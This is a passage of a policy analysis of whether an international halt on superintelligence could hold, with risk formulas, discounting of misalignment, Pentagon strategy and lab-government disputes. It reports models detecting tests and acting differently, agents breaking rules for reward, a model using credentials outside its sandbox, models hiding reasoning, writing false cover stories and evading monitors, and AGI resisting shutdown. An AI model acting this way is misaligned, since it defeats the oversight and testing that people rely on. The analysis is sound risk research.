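Rendall and colleagues also note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government that relies on test scores could therefore become more confident without good reason.

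Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that many commentators think safety research is advancing much more slowly than AI capabilities. If those commentators are right, a defector may build a system too strong for the control methods available at the time.

Officials may find a real incident more persuasive than a test result. In August 2026, OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation METR each published a report on a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

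The immediate political effect seems to have been modest, though it is hard to separate from the effect of other warnings. Rendall and colleagues cite a mid-September *New York Times* headline in which Washington "stirs, but mostly slumbers" as fears of catastrophe grow. That week, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown.

A modest reaction to such an incident could even be reasonable. Suppose an official believes there is a 5% chance that the country's developers would lose control of a superintelligence. If the incident is twice as likely if they would lose control as if they would not, the official should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. Someone who sees control as ordinary engineering expects faults on the way to safer systems, so they may think the incident almost equally likely in both cases and have little reason to change their estimate.

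### The most optimistic state

A halt lasts only if every capable state complies, so the lowest estimate of the risk matters more than the average one. Rendall and colleagues apply the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem, in which the least cautious of several parties may decide the outcome for everyone because any one of them can act alone.

Suppose the true risk is 20%, the break-even risk is 10%, and each government has a one-in-five chance of estimating the risk at less than 10%. If two governments could break the halt and their mistakes are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one will want to. With five governments, the chance is 67%. Governments that read the same research will make many of the same mistakes, so the chance would actually rise less with each added government.

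A government that is optimistic about controlling AI might be right, because its engineers might be better. But Field's survey suggests that it might instead be optimistic because its advisers have not considered how control could fail.

It is also unclear which government would be more optimistic. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America and Europe. If governments shared these views, Western ones would be more likely to think the risk worth taking. This is weak evidence, since Asia includes many countries besides China and respondents may now work outside the region where they took their first degree.

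One state's optimism about control can also lead another to break the halt, even if the second still believes that building is very dangerous. A government that puts its own risk of losing control at 25%, and considers ruin nine times as bad as victory is good, would keep the halt if it trusted its rival. But it might also consider a rival's superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, and think it could prevent the rival's by building first. In that case, it does better to break the halt if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will build.

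A government that is alone in thinking the loss-of-control risk is low should suspect that it has missed something. Normally, it could take other governments' restraint as a warning. Under a halt, that restraint is weaker evidence, because the others may be holding back only to keep their promise. The signatories would therefore learn more by exchanging their risk assessments, although a full assessment might also reveal how capable their systems are.

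### How progress in alignment weakens the offset

Better alignment methods make AI safer to build, and therefore more tempting to build during a halt. The table shows this for a state that values victory at 10 and ruin at −90, is sure its rival will comply, and estimates the risk correctly.

| Risk of losing control | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result of defecting | Resulting risk to the world |
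|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 18 | −10 | None, because the state complies |
| 12% | 8.8 | 10.8 | −2 | None, because the state complies |
| 8% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 2 | 8% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 1% |

If researchers cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the state switches from complying to defecting, and the world's risk rises from zero to 8%. Further progress lowers the world's risk again, so the danger is greatest when alignment has improved just enough to make defecting look worthwhile. But further progress also strengthens the state's incentive to defect. To keep the state in the halt, the treaty's penalties would have to reduce its payoff by more than 2 at an 8% risk and by more than 9 at a 1% risk.

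The situation is worse if confidence grows faster than safety. If the state believes that the risk has fallen to 8% when it is still 20%, it breaks the halt expecting to gain 2 but faces an expected loss of 10. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, much as the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever. A published method that works well on current models could cause such complacency even if its inventors said that it might fail on stronger ones.

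Alignment research should still continue, because a halt could never end safely without it. But the signatories should decide early how they will judge whether the risk has become acceptable. Otherwise each government will judge for itself, and the most optimistic one will be the first to conclude that it has.

### Continuing in order to learn control

A government might break the halt because it sincerely believes that continuing is the way to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for this belief before answering it. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over. Advanced AI could also do alignment research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. If progress on control depends on progress in capability, a halt stops both, and waiting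 does not make anyone safer.

Even a state that considers the overall risk too high can be tempted to defect if it expects to learn how hard control is before going further. Suppose the state in the table sees a 20% risk because it thinks control is equally likely to be easy, with a 2% risk, or hard, with a 38% risk. It could learn which is true from one more stage of development, but that stage itself carries a 2% risk of ruin. If the state would then continue only if control were easy, its expected result is about +2, so it does better to defect. If it would continue regardless, its expected result is about −12.

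Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress this ability to stop. They use a model from Carlsmith in which development is safe as long as developers can safely handle a higher level of capability than they have reached. Tests can show when capability is about to overtake safety, but the warning is of little use to a developer who cannot or will not stop. Much safety research consists of such tests. A race makes stopping harder, so it reduces the value of research that advocates of racing rely on.

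Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that speed reduces the amount of safety work. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Since nobody knows how much work the problem needs, they think it unwise to choose a course that succeeds only if the problem is fairly easy.

Finally, they point out that better alignment would not by itself keep AGI away from people who want to misuse it, produce an agreement between the United States and China, or stop competition from pushing people to hand more and more power to machines. Laws and institutions, which change slowly, have to deal with these problems. This is a good argument against hurrying, but it does not bear on whether a defector could learn to control its own system.

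Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are responding to people who want to race, and their point about speed applies less to a state that defects alone, because it has less need to hurry. But that state must still be willing to stop after a bad test result, when it has already taken the political risk of breaking a treaty and its officials may be looking for reasons to doubt the result. The result also has to be reliable, which is hard to ensure if the model can detect that it is being tested.

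A conditional halt also leaves more to study than the argument for continuing implies. The system that triggered the halt still exists, and the signatories could let researchers from several countries examine it under guard. If that work stopped producing new findings, the case for one more careful step would be stronger. The signatories could then take that step together, so a state whose real aim was to learn about control would not need to take it in secret.

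## How far national-security institutions discount misalignment

Discounting a risk means giving it less weight in a decision than its estimated probability and severity warrant. A government that discounts loss-of-control risk can break the halt even if it believes a high estimate of that risk. For example, its leaders may accept their analysts' estimate of a 20% chance of ruin but give it little thought when they decide.

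To include discounting in the break-even formula, multiply the loss D by a weight d, which is 1 for a government that counts the loss fully and 0 for one that ignores it. A government that is sure its rival will comply then acts as if defection were worth (1 − p)W − dpD, where W is the value of victory and p is the probability of losing control. This equals 0 when

p = W / (W + dD).

A government that is unsure of its rival also needs some confidence that the rival is complying. In Papenhausen's game, that confidence multiplied by d, the weight the government gives the loss, must be at least (1 − p)W / pD. A government that gives the loss less weight therefore needs stronger evidence of compliance from inspectors. The table shows both results for a government that considers ruin nine times as bad as victory is good.

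| Weight on the loss (d) | Break-even risk | Confidence in the rival needed at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 31% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 0.1 | 53% | Even certainty is not enough |

A government that gives the loss from misalignment a tenth of its proper weight will accept more than five times the risk it should. Milder discounting raises the break-even risk much less, but it can still make a halt fail by requiring more than inspectors can deliver.

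From the outside, discounting looks the same as optimism. A government that sees a 20% risk and gives the loss a tenth of its weight makes the same choice as one that sees a risk of about 2.4% and gives the loss full weight. Their choices can differ when the evidence changes. Suppose victory is worth 10 and ruin −90, and new tests convince both governments that the risk is 40%. The government that gives the loss full weight now expects to gain 6 and lose 36 by breaking the halt, so it keeps the halt. The one that discounts the loss also expects to gain 6 but counts the loss as only 3.6, so it still breaks the halt. Better research on controllability can correct a low risk estimate, but it may not change how much a government discounts the loss.

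Discounting also differs from caring less about the outcome. A leader who considers ruin half as bad as other people do should be modeled with a smaller D, given its full weight.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed and put their own survival first, so their argument doesn't allow for governments that discount misalignment. They make this assumption because advocates of racing assume much the same, and they point out that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it. But a government can know a lot about the benefits of superintelligence and pay little attention to the risk of misalignment, especially if different people brief it on each.

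### Why the loss may count for little

Officials may consider defeat by a rival as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The passage cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival.

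The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the government in the table gives the loss its full weight, thinks that if it complies its rival has an even chance of building superintelligence, and expects to prevent this by building first. Its break-even risk is 14.5% if it considers defeat a tenth as bad as extinction, 32.5% if it considers defeat half as bad, and 55% if it considers the two equally bad.

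A leader who would rather die than live under a rival's rule is not discounting misalignment. But the slogan was about conquest, and officials who worry about AI often fear falling behind. A state a year behind in AI can still defend itself with its army and nuclear weapons, unless the rival's lead proves decisive. Officials who treat every lag as conquest are weighing ruin from misalignment against a defeat that may never come, which favours defection just as a small d does.

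Defence ministries may also treat misalignment as an ordinary reliability fault. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2019), warns that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI endanger themselves as much as their opponents. But it adds that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat will come from humans. On this view, an unsafe AI resembles a missile with faulty guidance, which may hit its own side but whose fault engineers can then fix. If officials count the harm from a bad malfunction instead of the harm from ruin, and the malfunction is a tenth as bad, they have unintentionally cut d to 0.1.

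A visible rival can also distract institutions from a danger that nobody has yet experienced. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, wrote in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the American military pursues technological superiority largely to deter attacks, but deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. Danzig expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to lead to accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, so that the national-security establishment would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates". Superiority would make this worse, because other countries soon copy new technologies and may handle them less carefully.

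Danzig proposed moving some of the "immense energy" that the military devotes to preparing for malevolence into preparing for accidents. He also thought that nobody could reliably estimate the risks. That makes preparing for accidents harder to justify in a budget than preparing for a rival, because an analyst can count the rival's submarines and chips but has no comparable figure for loss of control.

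Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence and experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They criticize the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot currently conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Fearon's question is still fair for a planner, who has to request money for specific countermeasures. This difficulty helps explain why an institution might neglect the danger, but it is a weaker justification for doing so.

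Lobbying can draw even more attention to the rival. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

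Officials will also accept more risk if they overvalue victory. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays, describes states testing and fielding new weapons in response to hype about technology. If hype leads officials to value victory at three times its real worth, the break-even risk in the example rises from 10% to 25%, even though they give the loss its full weight.

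In his dissertation, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears studied why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity, a pattern he called "macrosecuritization failure". In securitization, leaders persuade people that something threatens their survival and justifies exceptional measures. Macrosecuritization is the same process on behalf of a much larger group, here all of humanity. Sears found that because no world body has the authority or the means to do this, success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. The dissertation's abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

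If Sears is right, an institution's d falls when relations between the great powers worsen, which is also when governments most want an advantage and least trust each other. The reply would then be weakest when a halt most depended on it. An agreed halt might keep d higher for a while, because it commits the great powers to a shared description of the danger.

As a remedy, Sears (2020) had earlier argued in *Existential security* for a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies this idea to nuclear weapons and argues that the strategic culture of rival great powers has supplied reasons for deterrence and obscured the case for protecting everyone. A state that ignores that case also fails by the standard of national security, because the nation would not survive the collapse of civilization.

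Matthew Rendall examined the same kind of failure in a 2026 article on the history of the bomb. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their comparison with nuclear complacency, and add that deterrence is nearly certain to fail in the long run. If the risk were, say, 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be 63%. Someone can accept the 1% estimate and still neglect most of the danger by looking only at the coming year.

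Personal incentives may also lead officials to discount misalignment. Legislators and journalists will ask who was responsible if a rival pulls ahead, but if control fails everywhere, there might be nobody left to hold an inquiry. Officials would suffer in that catastrophe too, so they have good private reasons to care about it. But their careers depend more on what their superiors ask them to report, which under the Pentagon's current AI strategy is mostly speed.

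### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out this strategy in a memo of 9 January. In it, the Secretary tells commanders and senior officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Out of context, the quotation looks like an official decision to ignore misalignment.

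The most natural reading of the sentence is that AI models may not behave quite as intended, since "alignment" is a standard term in AI and the memo is about AI models. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reads it this way. But the memo doesn't define alignment, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" and "aligns" in the ordinary office sense of agreeing with a plan or directive. The sentence also comes from a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, so it could conceivably mean that the department should use a system before all its offices agree on how to use it.

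Even on that reading, the sentence is about using AI that companies have already built. The memo does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. One of its projects gives leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, where an imperfect answer usually does little harm. Another develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Mistakes there could kill people but would be unlikely to destroy the United States. The judgement that delay is worse may well be right for much of this work, but it is not evidence that anyone at the Pentagon weighed the danger on which the reply depends and chose to accept it.

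The rest of the memo is more worrying, because it shows how the department might treat a warning. The secretary wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how they behave. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas including testing, evaluation and certification, and approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that are not set in law.

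The memo calls for measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage, effect on missions and the objectivity of models, but not of how often a system acts against its operators' intentions. The leading projects report their progress to the deputy secretary every month, with a focus on speed. An official who delayed a system because it behaved strangely in a test would therefore have to explain poor speed figures without a metric that showed the benefit of the delay.

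The sentence about alignment is also a standing instruction that settles the comparison in advance for any system, however imperfect its alignment. A department with a low estimate of the risk would need to reconsider if the estimate rose from 1% to 20%, but officials who applied this instruction literally would not. In that respect, the instruction resembles discounting the risk more than optimism about it, though a secretary who had a much more dangerous system in mind might have written it differently.

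The Department of the Navy, which includes the Navy and the Marine Corps, has since adopted the same trade-off in its strategy. According to The Decoder, the trade-off appears under a "Wartime Approach" to risk assessments and organizational hurdles. The strategy calls for language models and AI agents aboard warships and with Marine units that keep working when an enemy jams communications. An "AI War Council" would pre-approve wartime changes to the deployment rules. A crew cut off from shore could still switch a system off, but could not ask the developer why the system was behaving oddly.

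The repetition is only weak evidence that the Navy reached its own judgement about misalignment, because the January memo requires existing AI guidance across the department to conform to it. But it does show how one sentence from senior leadership can become a working assumption at lower levels.

The department also objects to some limits that developers set. The memo requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The Decoder reports that the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restricting fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then agreed to run its models on classified networks, with similar red lines but more reliance on contractual and technical safeguards. The dispute was mainly about what people may do with AI, but a developer that discovered a control problem would have to raise it with the same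 customer.

A military can want to adopt AI faster without discounting misalignment, since it can also prepare for accidents. Danzig, who wrote the 2018 warning, later said in a ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the Pentagon needs no wake-up call about AI but does need "to get out of bed". The memo, however, has a great deal about adopting AI quickly and almost nothing about preparing for accidents.

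There is less evidence for China. The Decoder mentions a Georgetown University study of thousands of procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army, which found tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and choosing targets. A foreign government can learn from this what the Chinese military wants, but not how much weight its commanders give to misalignment. An American official trying to guess whether China would keep a halt has to guess both China's d and its estimate of the risk.

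### Officials in simulated crises

RAND has put officials through simulated AI crises to learn how they might react. In each two-hour exercise, ten to sixteen players usually act as senior advisers to the US president. Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players first learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then hear that a leading American company believes it has built AGI and wants government support.

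Players who downplayed threats to humanity relative to the threat of falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. As far as the summary shows, the two groups disagreed about which threat deserved more weight, though they may also have disagreed about how likely a disaster was.

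Another result counts against Katzke and Futerman, whose argument implies that a state expecting a decisive advantage from AI should also be more afraid of losing control of it. Players who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They seem to have recognized the advantage without inferring the danger. A defender of the argument can answer that nobody had presented it to the players, and that AGI is less powerful than superintelligence.

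*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of "Robot Insurgency", a scenario in which the loss of control has already happened. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They first face a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker, which has turned vehicles, drones and water and power systems against their users and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

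The players first asked who had carried out the attack and whether China was involved. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, and they recognized that they could hardly do both.

Asking about China first was reasonable because the next step depended on the answer. The exercise also shows that officials can take loss of control very seriously once they know it has happened, so d in the formula can rise quickly. But many players thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible. A conditional halt depends on officials giving the danger its full weight while it is still a forecast. In a real crisis, they might spend the most valuable days suspecting each other.

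Newer exercises have included officials from outside the United States. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France play Cabinet members, with fifteen to twenty at each session. The crisis was criminal misuse of AI, so there was a human culprit to pursue. Such practice is useful, but it does not teach a cabinet how to respond to an AI that no one is directing.

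None of these games tests a halt. The players had two hours, a scenario someone else had written and no careers at stake. The reports describe the discussions without counting how many players took each side, so they can show that some officials discount misalignment but not what share do.

### Signs of caution

Armed forces have their own reasons to dislike machines that do not follow instructions. A weapon that chooses the wrong target may hit the troops who launched it, and a commander cannot plan around a system that behaves unpredictably. In a CNAS report (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, proposed seven principles for using autonomous weapons. The principles are meant to preserve human judgement and responsibility over the use of force, and to reduce the chance that people lose control of a weapon or that it attacks something by mistake.

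This caution would help sustain a halt only if it extended from weapons to the training of general systems. Militaries usually respond to an unreliable weapon by testing it, fixing it and keeping it out of service until it works. That requires continued development, which a halt forbids.

Some institutions have at least heard warnings about loss of control. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND had told US lawmakers that AGI could be misaligned, act beyond human control and, in an extreme case, resist being turned off. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped to host a day of exercises on AI and national security in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. Such attention is necessary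 for a high d, though it requires very little of a government.

The Cold War offers a precedent that required some sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American officials helped their main enemy keep control of weapons aimed at the United States because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Danzig likewise recommended that the United States help its opponents avoid accidents with AI, pathogens and computer viruses, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans.

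In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two rivals could agree on this partly because neither was eager to let a machine start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch. A weaker state that is losing ground might find automation attractive, and it would also have the most reason to break an AI halt.

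Such promises limit what a state allows a machine to decide, but not how capable a machine it may train, and a misaligned system could escape from a laboratory without having permission to launch anything. Danzig was sceptical of the promises even as a limit on machine decisions, judging that keeping "humans in the loop" brings little benefit, and less as technology advances. An officer who has seconds to approve a recommendation that nobody can explain has formal control of the decision but may add almost nothing to it.

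## When laboratories and governments estimate the risk differently

Models of AI races usually treat a state as one decision-maker with one estimate of the risk. In practice, the people who know most about a dangerous system work for the laboratory that built it, while the government decides whether the state keeps to the halt. The government might order the laboratory to continue, allow it to continue, or fail to notice that it has continued. If the laboratory and the government disagree about the risk, the state's choice depends on whose estimate prevails.

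Suppose a state values victory at 10 and ruin at −90, so its break-even risk is 10%, and it is sure its rival will comply. The table shows what the laboratory and the government each expect the state to gain or lose by defecting, first when the laboratory is more worried and then when the government is.

| Who is worried | Laboratory's estimate | Government's estimate | Result the laboratory expects | Result the government expects |
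|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20% | 2% | −10 | 8 |
| Government | 2% | 20% | 8 | −10 |

When only the laboratory is worried, the government orders it to continue. The government expects the order to gain the state 8, but if the laboratory is right, the state loses 10 on average. The laboratory's staff can resign in protest, but the most worried would probably go first, leaving the least worried to run the project.

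When only the government is worried, it keeps the halt, provided it can see what the laboratory is doing. A laboratory that thinks there is no danger might keep training and describe it as work the treaty allows. The halt is therefore safest if each side can stop the other, because it then fails only when both estimates of the risk are below 10%. If either side can continue alone, the halt fails when just one estimate is that low.

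A confident government could keep the halt without accepting the laboratory's figure in full. If it gave the laboratory's 20% estimate a weight of 45% and its own 2% estimate the remaining 55%, the average would be just over 10%, which would be enough for it to keep the halt. So it matters a good deal whether officials think the laboratory's warnings deserve nearly half the weight or almost none.

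### What the laboratories say

Some laboratory heads have given estimates well above 2%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. Both were speaking loosely about the whole future of AI. Amodei's figure may also include misuse and economic upheaval, so a government cannot infer from it how likely Anthropic is to lose control of a particular system.

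The companies' formal assessments are much less alarming because they concern models that already exist. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

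Amodei's 25% and Anthropic's rating of "low" can both be sincere. The rating covers one model under present safeguards, while the 25% covers everything that developers may build later. A government considering breaking a halt needs an estimate for the systems it would build next. If, to use invented numbers, today's model carried a risk of 0.1% and each new generation tripled the risk, the fifth successor would carry a risk of about 24%. An official who heard only that the current risk was low could easily approve all five successors.

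*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders believe researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

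These sources are anonymous and gave no probabilities, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. A model that escapes a test enclosure might be unable to survive for long outside it. Still, these sources know about systems that most officials have never examined and that the researchers who answered earlier surveys could not have seen.

The report also describes a gap between employees and executives within the companies. Multiple employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. A government that asks a laboratory for its risk estimate will normally hear from the executives. However, company leaders have also expressed concern publicly. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment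 wrote in September that progress was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Part of the dispute may therefore be about how much money to give up for safety rather than about the danger itself.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The point about internal models matters for a halt because a model that no customer uses can still do AI research for its owner and can still escape.

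### What officials say

President Trump has played down the danger but accepted some precautions. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Rendall and colleagues also quote his statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By early November he had softened his tone, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to the Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

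None of these statements contains an estimate of the risk. They suggest that the president is closer to the confident government in the table than to the worried one, though a politician who calls something a hoax in public may still ask for private briefings on it. His condition about China is at least compatible with a halt, because the United States would not fall behind if China kept to it too.

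Official Chinese warnings about AI have grown stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

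This language fits the judgment of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But an essay in a party journal does not commit the government to anything. China also trails the United States in AI, so it would benefit if its warnings slowed the United States down, whether or not Chinese leaders believed them.

Some government bodies test models themselves. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These findings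 support one important claim by the worried employees, that good test results are becoming harder to trust. However, British officials will not decide whether an American laboratory continues.

Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern has been rising for years. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks; the safety institutes founded since then; and President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. The order is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. An election can change a government's estimate of the risk by replacing the officials who make it, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

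### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, American officials were more cautious about a model than the company that built it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful model Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. ABC News called these export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

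The government's stated concerns in this case were about people misusing an obedient model, not about a model escaping control. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter seen by Reuters that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models. The government also told Anthropic that it knew of a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities.

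Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts then asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind.

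The government may also have had other motives for the order. It had already put Anthropic on a national-security blacklist in their dispute over military uses of the company's models. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

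Officials seem to have acted out of worry about powerful models in general, and not only out of a grudge against Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. It limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), even though OpenAI was on better terms with the Pentagon than Anthropic was.

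The government lifted the controls at the end of June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them without waiting to be asked. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), though he used the word differently from AI researchers.

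The episode is therefore poor evidence that officials fear losing control of AI. An official who worries about foreign spies has reason to keep a model away from foreigners, but no reason to halt its successor's training. The order did not tell Anthropic to halt any training. The episode does show that a worried government can act fast. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company announced the same day that it would comply. The government could probably stop a training run almost as quickly if it knew about the run and thought it dangerous.

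### Why the estimates stay apart

Laboratories and the government withhold information from each other. Laboratories know how their unreleased models behave and may tell officials little about the failures. The government finished its framework for testing advanced models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release it.

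Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the resulting policy as a series of interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules. A laboratory under such a policy cannot tell which finding will lead to an order to withdraw a product. Anthropic had to disable a model available to hundreds of millions of people over what it believed was a minor bypass. Other companies may decide to share as little bad news as possible.

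Officials may also suspect that a company's warning serves its own interests. Calling a model dangerously powerful advertises its power, and strict rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the government's private process might give some companies a head start.

A warning can lose most of its effect if a government suspects that the laboratory would give one even when its system was safe. Suppose the government thinks there is a 2% chance that the laboratory would lose control of its next system, and that the laboratory would certainly give a warning in that case. The warning's effect then depends on how often the government thinks the laboratory would also give one when the system was safe.

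| Chance of a warning about a safe system | Government's estimate after a warning | Choice at a 10% break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 17% | Keep the halt |
| 20% | About 9% | Break the halt |
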